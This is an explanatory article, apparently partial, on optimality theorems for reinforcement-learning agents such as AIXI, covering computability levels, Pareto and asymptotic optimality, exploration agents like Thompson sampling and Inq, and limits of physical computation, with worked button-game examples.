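# Optimality theorems for agents and the limits of physical computation

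## What is an optimality theorem for an agent?

An optimality theorem for an agent is a proof that a policy or program does best, by a stated criterion, among a stated class of competitors in a stated class of environments. An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a chess program, a robot, or an abstract function that nobody has built. Theorists in decision theory, computer science and machine learning use these theorems to define precisely what it means to act as well as possible.

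Some of the best-known optimality theorems concern agents that no computer could run. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over all (semi)computable environments. Other theorems identify the best program for a particular machine, and their relevance depends on how closely that machine resembles a physically possible one.

### Agents, environments and value

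An agent interacts with its environment in rounds. In each round, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and outgoing data packets, and whose observations come from cameras and other sensors. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or a distribution over actions, for every history. An environment is a rule that gives a distribution over percepts for every history and action.

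The value of a policy π in an environment ν is the total reward to expect from following it. If the interaction never ends, that total may be infinite, so theorists usually discount. They multiply the reward r at round t by a weight γ, choosing weights with a finite sum:

$$V_\nu^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma_t r_t\right]$$

Take a machine with two buttons, which the agent gets to press twice. The left button always pays 0.5. The right button pays either 1 or nothing. In a "generous" environment it pays with probability 0.8, and in a "mean" environment with probability 0.1. The agent does not know which environment it faces and gives each a prior probability (its probability before any evidence) of one half. Two rounds need no discounting, and there are only six ways to play without tossing coins:

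| Policy | Value if generous | Value if mean | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then left | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Left, then right | 1.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Right, then left | 1.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Right, then right | 1.60 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Right; then right if it paid, left if not | 1.54 | 0.56 | 1.05 |
| Right; then left if it paid, right if not | 1.36 | 0.24 | 0.80 |

The 1.54 is the sum of an expected 0.8 from the first press, 0.64 from the 0.8 chance of pressing right again (worth 0.8), and 0.1 from the 0.2 chance of switching to left (worth 0.5). An agent that knew the environment was generous would press right twice, and one that knew it was mean would press left twice. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in does best by pressing right first and using the result to choose its second press.

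The two environments make up this agent's hypothesis class, the set of environments to which it gives non-zero prior probability. Real theorems use far larger classes but have the same components.

This whole set-up treats the agent as separate from its environment, with actions and percepts as the only traffic between them. Leike calls this the dualistic model and notes that it is accurate for a program playing chess or Go, but often false of agents in the real world, whose environment also computes them. (Some newer work starts from that fact: *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) models the environment as a computation that also simulates the agent.)

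### Turing machines and levels of computability

Intuitively, a task is computable if someone can write instructions that a machine can follow to complete it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* points out that which instructions count as workable may depend on the machine. A proof about what agents can compute must therefore refer to a fixed machine.

The usual choice is the Turing machine. It has an unlimited tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the rules use the symbol the head reads to determine what it writes, which way it moves and whether it halts. For example, to add one to a number written as a row of strokes, the head moves right past the strokes, writes another stroke in the first blank cell, and halts. Turing devised these machines in 1936 for computing real numbers (De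 Mol 2018, *Turing Machines*). Every general model of computation proposed since computes only functions that a Turing machine can compute, though the models can differ in how many steps they take.

A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine, given a description of that machine and its input. An ordinary computer approximates one because it can run whatever program is loaded, within the limits of its memory. AIXI's prior gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, but the length of an environment's program can depend on which universal machine runs it. Anyone who uses such a prior therefore has to choose a reference machine first.

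Some well-defined functions have no program that computes them. For example, Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program halts on that input. But some of these functions are closer to computable than others. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) classifies real-valued functions by how hard it is to determine whether f(x) is greater than a given rational number q.

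A function is computable if a program can always decide whether the function's value exceeds a given number. For the square root, a program can check whether √2 exceeds 1.4 by squaring 1.4 and comparing the result, 1.96, with 2.

A function is lower semicomputable if a program can produce lower bounds that rise towards its true value, without necessarily showing how close they are. For a yes/no question, this means the program can confirm every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". For example, let f be 1 for programs that halt and 0 for the rest. We can approximate f by guessing 0, running the program, and permanently raising the guess to 1 if the program halts. As long as the program is still running, the guess of 0 might have to change.

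A function is limit-computable if some program produces a sequence of guesses that converges to the right answer. The program need not signal when its guesses are good enough, and the guesses may go down as well as up. For example, let g be 1 if exactly one of two given programs halts, and 0 otherwise. The guess starts at 0, changes to 1 when one program halts, and returns to 0 if the other halts too. The guess changes at most twice, but there is no general way to tell whether a 1 will last.

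Some functions are not even limit-computable, meaning that no computable sequence of guesses always settles on the right answer. One example is the function that indicates whether a program halts on every possible input. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should at least be limit-computable, since otherwise it could not guide practical research. They prove that AIXI is not. This standard is lenient because, although a limit-computable agent could be stopped at any moment for a preliminary answer, nobody would know how long to run it before its answer was final.

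### The form of the theorems

An optimality theorem has four parts: a class of environments, a class of competitors Π, a criterion, and a policy π* that meets it. Where the criterion is a single score J, the theorem has the form

$$J(\pi^*) \ge J(\pi) \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi$$

The button table contains a small optimality theorem. The environments are the generous one and the mean one, the competitors are the six policies, the criterion is the equally weighted average, and the winner is the policy that tests the right button and follows the result. The proof is a calculation of each policy's average score. Adding policies that toss coins would not change the winner, because the score of such a policy is an average of scores in the table.

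A different criterion can give a very different result. A policy is Pareto optimal if no competitor does at least as well in both environments and strictly better in one. Five of the six policies meet this criterion, so meeting it is not much of a distinction. Only the policy in the last row fails, because the one above it does better in both environments. Whether a policy is Pareto optimal also depends on which policies it competes with. Suppose we add a randomized policy that presses left twice with probability 0.4 and otherwise uses the winning test policy. It scores about 1.32 in the generous environment and 0.74 in the mean one, so the two policies that each score 1.30 and 0.60 are no longer Pareto optimal.

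Other criteria concern the long run. A policy is self-optimising if its value converges to the highest possible value in every environment of the class as experience grows. This demands a lot of the class, because a single policy must succeed in every environment in it, but it doesn't limit how badly the policy performs while it is learning.

Some optimality theorems are close to being definitions. For a known environment, Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines the best agent as the policy with the greatest expected total reward, and remarks that its optimality is obvious by construction. With a finite lifetime and finitely many actions and percepts, there are only finitely many policies to compare, so at least one must have the greatest expected reward. With two actions and two possible percepts per round, an agent that lives for ten rounds has 2¹⁰²³ deterministic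 policies, a number with 308 digits. Working backwards from the last round is far quicker than listing them all, but the existence proof would still hold if listing were the only method.

So a theorem can be sound and still give no information about how much computation it takes to find or run the optimal agent. Whether it accounts for that computation depends on where, if anywhere, it includes a model of computation, which is a formal account of what a machine can do in one step, what memory it has and what resources each operation uses. A theorem can include such a model in three places.

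One assumption concerns the choice of environments. Hutter assumes that the unknown environment follows a computable probability distribution. Leike works with both computable and lower semicomputable classes and considers the restriction weak, arguing that current quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable and that no evidence points to an incomputable universe. The proofs still use this restriction on the world.

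An optimality theorem also depends on which agents the optimal one is compared with. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* distinguishes an agent function, a mapping from sequences of percepts to actions, from an agent program, which a machine runs to implement that mapping. Feasible(M) is the set of agent functions that some program on a machine M implements. It is much smaller than the set of computable functions, because a feasible agent has to produce its action at the right moment, whereas a computable function only has to be computed eventually. The best agent function overall is often not in Feasible(M). A "bounded-optimal" program is the best of those that M can run, so at least one exists whenever M has only finitely many programs.

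Thinking also takes time. In Hutter's and Leike's rounds, the environment waits until the agent moves. Tournament chess has a clock, and Russell and Subramanian point out that a program could search the game to its end, find the best move in each position, and still lose on time. In the button game, even a small penalty for delay can change which policy is best. Suppose that checking the first payout and acting on it causes a delay that reduces the reward by 0.06. The test policy is then worth 0.99 on average, and the best policy is to press left twice without thinking.

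### Two meanings of "realisable"

The word "realisable" has two largely unrelated uses in this subject. An agent is physically realisable if some system that obeys the laws of physics could implement it. In learning theory, "realizability" is an assumption about the world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) defines it as the assumption that the environment generating the observations has nonzero probability in the agent's prior, which means the true environment is in the hypothesis class.

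An agent can be easy to build even if its class doesn't include the true environment. Any laptop could run the test policy from the button game. But suppose the real machine is neither generous nor mean, and its right button gives a reward of 0 on the first press and 1 on every later press. The test policy presses right, gets 0, switches to left and finishes with 0.5. The policy in the last row of the table, the worst of the six on average, presses right again and finishes with 1. The theorem still holds, because it covers only the generous and mean machines.

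The assumption about the world can also hold for an agent that no computer could implement. If AIXI faces the generous machine, the environment is computable and so lies in AIXI's hypothesis class, but AIXI itself is not computable. Demski and Garrabrant describe AIXI as made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than the environments it reasons about. This difference can also make the assumption about the world fail. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that if the environment contains another agent implementing AIXI, the environment may no longer belong to AIXI's class.

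A Bayesian agent, one that updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, keeps a guarantee about prediction even when the true environment is not in its class of hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant explain that its total loss, measured by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, exceeds that of any hypothesis in the class by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior probability. For a hypothesis with a prior of one half, the excess is at most one bit, whatever the true environment does. But an agent that predicts nearly as well as the better of two wrong hypotheses may still act badly, and the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions assume that the true environment is in the class.

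Failure of physical realisability is a different kind of problem because it doesn't affect the proof. A theorem about AIXI is true even in a universe that cannot contain AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a programmer who complains that nobody would ever run a theorist's model. The theorist replies that the model is meant to help us understand something that also matters for models people can run. Demski and Garrabrant side with the theorist, but add that sometimes the feature that makes a model intractable also makes it too unlike the thing it was supposed to explain.

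Suppose a theorem proves that one policy scores at least as high as every other policy, but no physical agent can follow that policy. Then no policy that a physical agent can follow scores higher by the same criterion. The proof alone does not show that any of these policies comes close to the optimal score, or that the best of them resembles the optimal policy.

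## What has been proved about agents with unlimited computation?

Most theorems about agents with unlimited computation concern AIXI and its relatives. Four proved claims about AIXI are easy to confuse: that it maximises value under its own prior, that its predictions converge to the truth, that it is Pareto optimal, and that it is self-optimising in any class of environments where some policy is self-optimising. These claims differ greatly in how much they imply about the rewards AIXI would get.

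### The AIXI decision rule

Suppose AIXI lives for m rounds and has reached round t. It chooses its next action by this rule:

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

$$\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})\text{ begins with }e_{1:m}}2^{-|p|}$$

Here a is an action, and e is a percept that includes the reward r. The sum in brackets is the total reward the agent will receive from now until the end of its life. ξ is the probability that AIXI assigns to a sequence of percepts if it takes a given sequence of actions.

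The second line derives that probability from all programs p for the reference machine U whose output, given the actions, begins with the right percepts. Each of these programs contributes 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth. AIXI learns because programs that contradict the history so far drop out of the sum.

The maxima and sums alternate because the agent chooses its actions but not its percepts. In the button game from earlier, let ξ be the equal mix of the generous and mean machines, and suppose the agent presses right first. The button pays with probability 0.45. If it does, the probability that the machine is generous rises to 8/9 and another right press is worth 0.72, so right is again the maximizing action. If it doesn't, which has probability 0.55, the probability that the machine is generous falls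 to 2/11 and a right press is worth only 0.23, so the maximizing action is left, which is worth 0.5. The total is 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.72 + 0.55 × 0.5, or 1.05, the winning score in the table.

The same rule works for other hypothesis classes. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) gives each environment ν in a class M a positive weight w and defines the Bayes mixture ξ as the weighted average of the environments. AIXI uses one such mixture, in which an environment's weight halves for every extra bit in its shortest program. If the agent never dies, a discounted sum of rewards replaces the plain sum.

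### Maximal value under its own prior

The value of a policy in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the individual environments:

$$V_\xi^\pi=\sum_{\nu\in M}w_\nu V_\nu^\pi$$

AIXI maximises this average by definition, so no policy achieves a higher one. This proves the first claim, but the average uses AIXI's own weights and may be a poor guide to how well AIXI does in its actual environment.

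Hutter also proves that a mixture agent can't expect to do better than an agent that knows its environment. In the button game, the informed agent gets 1.60 from the generous machine and 1.00 from the mean one, an average of 1.30. The uninformed agent gets 1.05, which is 0.25 less, because it doesn't know which machine it faces.

### Predictions that converge

The second claim does concern the true environment μ, and it requires μ to be in the hypothesis class. Leike proves that, whatever policy the agent follows, the value it expects from that policy converges to the policy's real value with probability one. The agent's mixture of hypotheses gives any percepts at least w times the probability that μ gives them, where w is the prior weight of μ, so the evidence can't make the agent rule out μ.

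However, this covers only the policy the agent follows. Suppose the button game never ends and each round counts 10% less than the one before, so that the whole future counts as much as ten rounds at full weight. Suppose also that the agent gives the generous machine a probability of only 1%. On a generous machine, switching to the right button would gain 0.3 per round, or 3 in total, so the chance of discovering this is worth at most 0.03. On a mean machine, a single press of the right button loses 0.4, so the expected loss from trying it is about 0.4. The agent therefore presses left forever. It predicts the left button's results perfectly, but if the machine is generous, the agent never discovers this.

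### Pareto optimality

The third claim follows because AIXI has the highest weighted average of any policy. All the weights are positive, so a policy that did at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in one would have a higher weighted average, which is impossible.

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so Pareto optimality does not distinguish good policies from bad ones. Suppose a policy π were not Pareto optimal. Then some other policy would do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. There must be a history, possible under both policies, after which they choose different actions. We can construct an environment that reproduces the percepts in this history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action, and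 0 forever if it doesn't. π does better than the other policy there, which is a contradiction. This environment is computable even if π isn't, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action.

Adding one machine to the button game can make a bad policy Pareto optimal. With two machines in the class, the policy in the last row of the table (press right, then switch if it paid and stay if it didn't) was the only one of the six that wasn't Pareto optimal. The third machine pays 1 for pressing right first, 1 more for then pressing left, and nothing for anything else. The last-row policy scores 2 on this machine, and the policy that used to dominate it scores 1. No other policy dominates it either, so it is now Pareto optimal. A class with every computable environment contains a machine that does this for each policy, even one that repeats a single action forever.

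Hutter has a stronger version, balanced Pareto optimality, under which a rival's weighted gains in some environments can't exceed its weighted losses in others. This does exclude most policies, but the weights determine how large a gain a given loss can offset. For example, a rival that loses 0.0005 in an environment with a 10-bit program may gain up to 0.512 in one with a 20-bit program. Leike also shows that a policy is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when it has the highest value under the prior. The surviving part of the Pareto claim is therefore equivalent to the first claim, and it also depends on the choice of reference machine.

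### The self-optimising theorem

The fourth and most substantial claim concerns an agent's average reward per round over a lifetime of m rounds. Suppose some policy, which may depend on m, has an average reward that approaches the best possible in every environment in M as m grows. Hutter proves that the mixture agent's average reward then approaches the best possible too.

To see why, let D be a policy's shortfall in an environment, meaning the highest possible value there minus the policy's value. Write ξ for the mixture agent and c for the comparison policy. The proof has four steps:

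1. The weighted shortfall in the true environment is at most the sum of the weighted shortfalls in all environments: $w_\mu D_\mu(\xi)\le\sum_\nu w_\nu D_\nu(\xi)$. This holds because no shortfall is negative. *Premise: the true environment is in the class, so the sum has a term for it.*
2. The mixture agent's total is no greater than the comparison policy's: $\sum_\nu w_\nu D_\nu(\xi)\le\sum_\nu w_\nu D_\nu(c)$. *Premise: the agent exactly maximises value under the mixture.*
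3. Divided by m, the comparison policy's total goes to zero. *Premises: a suitable comparison policy exists, rewards are bounded, and the class is countable with weights that have a finite sum.* The last two prevent an endless tail of environments from keeping the total up.
4. Dividing by the weight of the true environment gives the result. *Premise: that weight is positive.*

$$\frac{1}{m}D_\mu(\xi)\;\le\;\frac{1}{w_\mu}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_\nu w_\nu D_\nu(c)\;\to\;0$$

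The second step relies on unlimited computation. If an agent only came within ε of the maximum per round, its bound would have an extra term of ε divided by the weight of the true environment. For an environment with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, ε would have to be below about 10⁻³⁰ for the bound to be informative. The agent might do much better than its bound, but this theorem would give no reason to expect that.

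The result depends most on the premise that the comparison policy exists. Hutter shows that one exists for ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the current action and the last percept, and "ergodic" means that some policy visits every state infinitely often. The comparison policy acts at random for about m^(2/3) of its m rounds, estimates how the environment works, and then follows the best policy for its estimate. In a life of a million rounds, it explores for about 10,000 rounds, or 1% of the time, and its estimates have errors of around 1%, with both percentages shrinking as m grows.

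The guarantee can still take a very long time to become informative. For a finite class of these environments, the bound on the mixture agent's shortfall shrinks in proportion to m^(-1/3), where m is the number of rounds. If the true environment has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the other constants equal one, the bound drops below the maximum reward only after about 10⁹⁰ rounds.

A second version of the theorem, for an agent that never dies, concerns discounted future value from the current round onwards. The proof is nearly the same, except that the agent's current weights replace its prior weights. Hutter therefore has to show that the weight of the true environment doesn't fall towards zero as evidence comes in, which is true with probability one.

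Leike calls this version a source of great confusion, because it is easy to overlook which histories it covers. The comparison policies must approach the optimum from the histories that actually arise, whichever agent produced them. If the agent has pressed the left button a thousand times, a comparison policy starts from there, with no information about the right button, and must still get nearly all the remaining value. With the 10% discount it can't, because even a short test uses up a fixed share of that value. With weights such as 1/k² for round k, the agent's horizon (roughly, how far ahead it looks) keeps growing, and the share used up by a test becomes negligible. So the mixture agent is self-optimising for ergodic Markov decision processes with weights like these, and the agent that pressed left forever is not a counterexample.

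### A class with a trap

AIXI's own class is much larger, and Leike and Hutter point out that it does not admit self-optimising policies. Two environments are enough to show this for average reward. In both, the agent opens one of two doors in the first round, and its later actions don't affect its reward. In environment A, the left door leads to "heaven" and the right door to "hell", where the rewards in every round are 1 and 0 respectively. In environment B, the doors are the other way round.

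| Policy in the first round | Average reward in A | Average reward in B | Larger shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Right | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Left with probability 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Left with probability 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

These numbers don't depend on how many rounds are played. For any policy, the shortfalls in A and B add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more, and no policy can be self-optimising. A mixture agent that gives A a probability of 0.9 opens the left door and expects an average reward of 0.9. If it is in B, it gets nothing from then on, even though its choice was optimal under its own prior.

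Both environments have short programs, so AIXI gives both positive weight. Extra computation wouldn't help, since the agent has no evidence about the doors when it chooses.

However, this example depends on counting rewards from the start. Once an agent is in hell, the best future value available is 0, which is what the agent gets, so its shortfall is zero. Every policy in this example is therefore optimal from the second round on if only future rewards count.

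### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, use the standard of future value and ask whether any agent at all can learn to act optimally in every deterministic computable environment. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall in future value goes to zero in every environment of the class:

$$V_\mu^*(h_t)-V_\mu^\pi(h_t)\to 0$$

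Here h is the history the policy itself has produced by round t. This condition is easier to satisfy than Hutter's second version, where the history may come from someone else's choices. A policy is weakly asymptotically optimal if its average shortfall over all rounds so far goes to zero. Such a policy may make serious mistakes infinitely often, as long as the fraction of rounds they take up goes to zero. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that under both definitions an agent that walks into hell counts as optimal, and think this is probably unavoidable when mistakes can be permanent.

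Even so, AIXI doesn't meet the weak standard. Hutter had conjectured that it would, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. The argument, as Leike presents it, uses an environment where a safe action pays 0.5 per round and exploring means going without reward for nearly the agent's whole horizon. If the agent kept exploring, it would learn to expect almost no reward from doing so. But it also gives this environment a fixed positive weight, so it expects at least some fixed positive value from playing safe. It must therefore stop exploring at some point. A second environment is identical up to that point, but exploring afterwards leads to a reward of 1 in every round. Because the agent has stopped exploring, it never discovers this and permanently loses 0.5 of value.

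The non-existence proof for strong optimality has a similar structure, but covers every deterministic policy. Take an environment where "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0, and discount by 10% per round. An agent about to play "down" three times in a row has a future value of at most 0.36, when it could have 0.5. A strongly optimal agent must therefore stop doing this after some round T. Now change the environment after round T, so that the third "down" in a row and every later "down" give a reward of 1. The agent sees the same percepts as before, because it never plays "down" three times in a row. It gets a value of at most 0.5, while playing "down" from any point on would give 0.81. Lattimore and Hutter prove this for all computable discount functions, with the length of the block adjusted to the agent's horizon.

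Weak optimality allows the agent to keep testing such blocks, and whether this is enough depends on discounting. Under geometric discounting, the weights fall by a constant factor per round. If they fall by 10% per round, half of the remaining value always lies within the next seven rounds. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent and prove that it is weakly asymptotically optimal under geometric discounting. The agent keeps a list of all the environments in the class and acts as if the first one consistent with its history were true. At round t it also starts, with probability 1/t, a burst of random actions lasting about log t rounds. Around round one million, these bursts take up only about 14 rounds in a million. But they keep occurring and getting longer, so eventually one follows the truly optimal policy by chance for long enough to expose any important error in the agent's model.

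Now let round k have weight 1/(k(k+1)). At round 1,000, half the remaining value lies in the next 1,000 rounds, and at round one million, half lies in the next million. To test a course of action properly, the agent needs a number of rounds comparable to the number it has already completed. If it runs such tests infinitely often, its average shortfall never goes to zero, but if it eventually stops testing, it may miss a better course of action. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal under this discounting, even with unlimited computation.

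Their proof that no computable policy is asymptotically optimal is much shorter. Given a computable policy π, let the environment run π on the history so far and give a reward of 1 if the agent's action differs from π's, and 0 otherwise. This environment is computable because π is. The best possible value is 1, but π always gets 0. The argument fails if π is not computable, because the environment can't be computed either.

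Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a computable policy with access to random numbers could succeed, though they thought it unlikely. A small change to their environment suggests that such a policy can't, at least if its action probabilities are themselves computable. With two actions, the environment can calculate those probabilities and give a reward of 1 only for the less likely action, which limits the policy to about half of the optimal value.

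How worrying this is depends on the environments we expect the agent to face. Lattimore and Hutter note that the environment in their proof is adversarial and roughly as complex as the policy. The world doesn't generally seem to be like that, they say, but an environment that is itself a learning agent might be. For some smaller classes of environments, such as deterministic Markov decision processes with finitely many states and rational rewards, their exploring agent needs only a computer and a source of random numbers.

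### Agents that explore more

Later agents do better than the 2011 results might suggest they could, partly because they choose some actions at random and partly because their designers define success differently.

Thompson sampling is the simplest of them. The agent picks an environment at random, using the probabilities it currently assigns, follows the best policy for that environment for one horizon, and then picks again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that its shortfall goes to zero in mean for any countable class of environments, including ones that involve chance. The mean is taken over possible histories, so the agent may still make bad mistakes infinitely often if their probability goes to zero. Weak optimality averages over the rounds of one history, and neither property implies the other. Leike leaves open whether Thompson sampling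 is weakly optimal.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because the agent commits to a plan for a whole horizon. In Leike's example, the agent infinitely often takes the first step of a pointless two-step detour. Turning back would then be best, and would be worth 0.45 if rewards are discounted by 10% per step. But the agent has committed to the second step, so its plan is worth at most 0.405.

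*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) solves this problem with an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length and explores with a probability that rises with the information it expects to gain. It makes a new random choice in every round, so it never has to finish an expedition. Its prior leaves it only a finite amount of information to gain, so its probability of exploring goes to zero. The paper proves that if Inq's horizon stays bounded, Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance.

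This doesn't contradict the non-existence proof, which assumes the policy is deterministic. A deterministic agent that explores in a given round takes the full loss from exploring. If an agent instead explores with probability 1/t in round t, its expected loss from exploring in round t goes to zero as t grows, yet it explores infinitely often, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

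The table also includes BayesExp, an agent by Tor Lattimore that alternates between following AIXI's rule and seeking information.

| Agent | Environments | What goes to zero | Condition on discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent | Deterministic and computable | Average shortfall over rounds | Geometric |
| BayesExp | Any countable class | Average shortfall over rounds | Horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age |
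| Thompson sampling | Any countable class | Average shortfall over possible histories | None |
| Inq | All computable | Shortfall itself, with probability one | Bounded horizon |

None of these guarantees limits what the agent loses while it is learning. Leike describes a set of slot machines, each with one arm known to always pay slightly less than 1, one unknown arm that pays 1, and other arms that pay nothing. With 1,001 arms and a known arm that pays 0.999, an impatient Bayesian agent stays with the known arm and loses a total of 1 over 1,000 rounds. Thompson sampling looks for the arm that pays 1 and loses about 500, even if it abandons each useless arm after one try. Only Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal, but almost anyone playing 1,000 rounds would prefer the Bayesian agent.

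Leike proves that Thompson sampling's total loss grows more slowly than the number of rounds if the agent can recover from its mistakes and the discounting is reasonably regular. Recovery here means that the effect of past bad actions on the reward the agent can still earn goes to zero over time. The two-door example violates the recovery condition because the agent gets only one choice.

Without such a condition, thorough exploration can be fatal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, assume that the true environment never offers near-maximal rewards forever. There is then always a computable environment, consistent with everything the agent has seen, in which a neglected course of action leads to something better, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying everything. If it keeps getting opportunities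 to do something that has at least a fixed chance of destroying it, then with probability one it will eventually be destroyed. Otherwise, the opportunities run out. The paper calls this incapacitation, because a real-world agent that can no longer destroy itself has probably lost most of its other abilities.

The theorem puts no bound on when any of this happens, and destruction might take far longer than anyone cares about. But asymptotic optimality has no deadline either, and an agent that has destroyed itself still satisfies the definition. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose giving up the guarantee of asymptotic optimality. Their agent, Mentee, explores by handing control to a mentor, and they prove only that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor. In a simple simulated environment with permanent mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and the asymptotically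 optimal agents.

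## Could a physical system be the optimal agent?

No Turing machine can compute AIXI's policy. This rules out a physical AIXI only if no physical system can compute more than a Turing machine, which is a claim about physics. Even the parts of AIXI's calculation that a Turing machine can do would also soon take more operations than the observable universe could have performed so far.

### How far AIXI is from being computable

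Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not computable, whichever reference machine defines its prior. Suppose a program did compute AIXI's policy. Then, as for any computable policy, we could construct an environment that rewards only actions the policy doesn't take. In this version, a single deviation earns a reward of 1 forever. AIXI's prior gives this environment a positive weight w. AIXI's predictions of what happens under its own policy converge to the truth, so it eventually expects less than w from following that policy. But deviating has an expected value of at least w, because nothing AIXI observes lowers this environment's weight. AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its policy.

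The result that AIXI is not even limit-computable applies only to AIXI as Hutter originally defined it for an endless life, with a specially chosen reference machine. The problem arises because environments can end, which happens when the program generating the percepts gets stuck and never produces another one. Hutter's original definition counts rewards only in histories that go on forever. If one action gives a reward of 1 before the environment ends, and another gives 0.01 followed by zero reward forever, the original agent chooses the second.

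To tell whether a reward counts, this agent must determine whether its environment will ever end. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that specifies a program and then offers two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 0.5 every round. The risky action gives 1, but before each reward the environment runs the program on a new input, and it gets stuck if the program never halts on that input. The risky action is better exactly when the program halts on every input, and whether it does is, as noted earlier, not limit-computable. If the reference machine gives this environment enough weight, even an agent that only has to come within one ninth of the best value must choose correctly.

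Their solution is to count every reward the agent receives, whether or not the environment ends later. Rewards are never negative, so looking further ahead can only add to this total, and the value of each action becomes limit-computable.

Ties are still a problem. Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 0.5. A program's estimates for them might be 0.501 and 0.499, then 0.4999 and 0.5001, with the lead changing forever. Both estimates converge, but the recommended action never settles. An agent that only has to come within some fixed ε of the best value can avoid this, for example by keeping its current recommendation until another action is ahead by a fixed margin. If the estimates converge, that can happen only finitely many times.

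| Agent with an endless life | Exactly optimal | Within a fixed ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, original definition | Not limit-computable for some reference machines | Not limit-computable for some reference machines |
| AIXI, counting every reward | Not computable, possibly not limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| Agent that knows its computable environment | Limit-computable | Computable |

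For the middle row, the proofs show that exact AIXI is at most one level above the limit-computable functions, but not that it is that hard. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) accordingly says only that it "may be" that hard. The last row shows that near-optimal planning in a known, computable environment is computable, at least if the discounting is computable too. It is AIXI's universal prior that makes even near-optimal behaviour incomputable.

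Leike and Hutter point out that for any fixed lifetime, AIXI's policy is a finite table, and every finite table is computable. With two actions, two percepts and ten rounds, the table has 1,023 entries of one bit each, so it would fit on a memory chip. A chip that happened to contain the right bits would act exactly as AIXI does for all ten rounds. But no single program can produce the right table for every lifetime.

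### Why limit-computable agents have no deadline

We can stop a limit-computable agent's computation at any moment and use its current answer, but we may not be able to tell whether that answer is correct. Suppose the agent's prior puts most of its weight on an environment where the left button gives a reward of 0.5 per round, and the right button gives 1 per round if a certain program halts and nothing if it doesn't. The computation's answer is left for as long as the program is still running. If the program halts after 10¹⁰⁰ steps, the answer changes to right at that point, and until then nothing distinguishes this case from one where left is correct.

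No formula can give the time at which to stop waiting, because we could use it to solve the halting problem. We would run a program until the time given by the formula, and if it hadn't halted by then, it never would. Leike and Hutter prove that for some reference machines, every policy close enough to AIXI's has to answer such halting questions. The approximation theorem therefore doesn't limit how bad our answer may be when we stop.

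A procedure that is certain to stop is very different from limit computation. In *Decisions over Sequences*, Bhardwaj and Chatterjee (2026) consider decision makers who look through an endless sequence of items drawn from a finite set. They prove that if a decision maker eventually stops on every sequence, then there is a single deadline by which they stop on all sequences. Like limit computation, a rule such as "choose the red item if one ever appears, and otherwise the first item" has no deadline, because on a sequence without red items it is never safe to stop looking.

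Agents that explore more than AIXI have the same problem. No computable deterministic policy is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Leike constructs a limit-computable agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal in all of them under suitable discounting, but its computation also does not indicate when its choice of action is final.

### The physical Church-Turing thesis

The original Church-Turing thesis, from 1936, is about human "computers", clerks who calculated by following rules. The thesis is that a Turing machine can compute anything that an idealised clerk with unlimited time and paper can. Turing argued that a clerk can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance, has finitely many relevant states of mind, and alters one symbol at a time, so a Turing machine can imitate each step.

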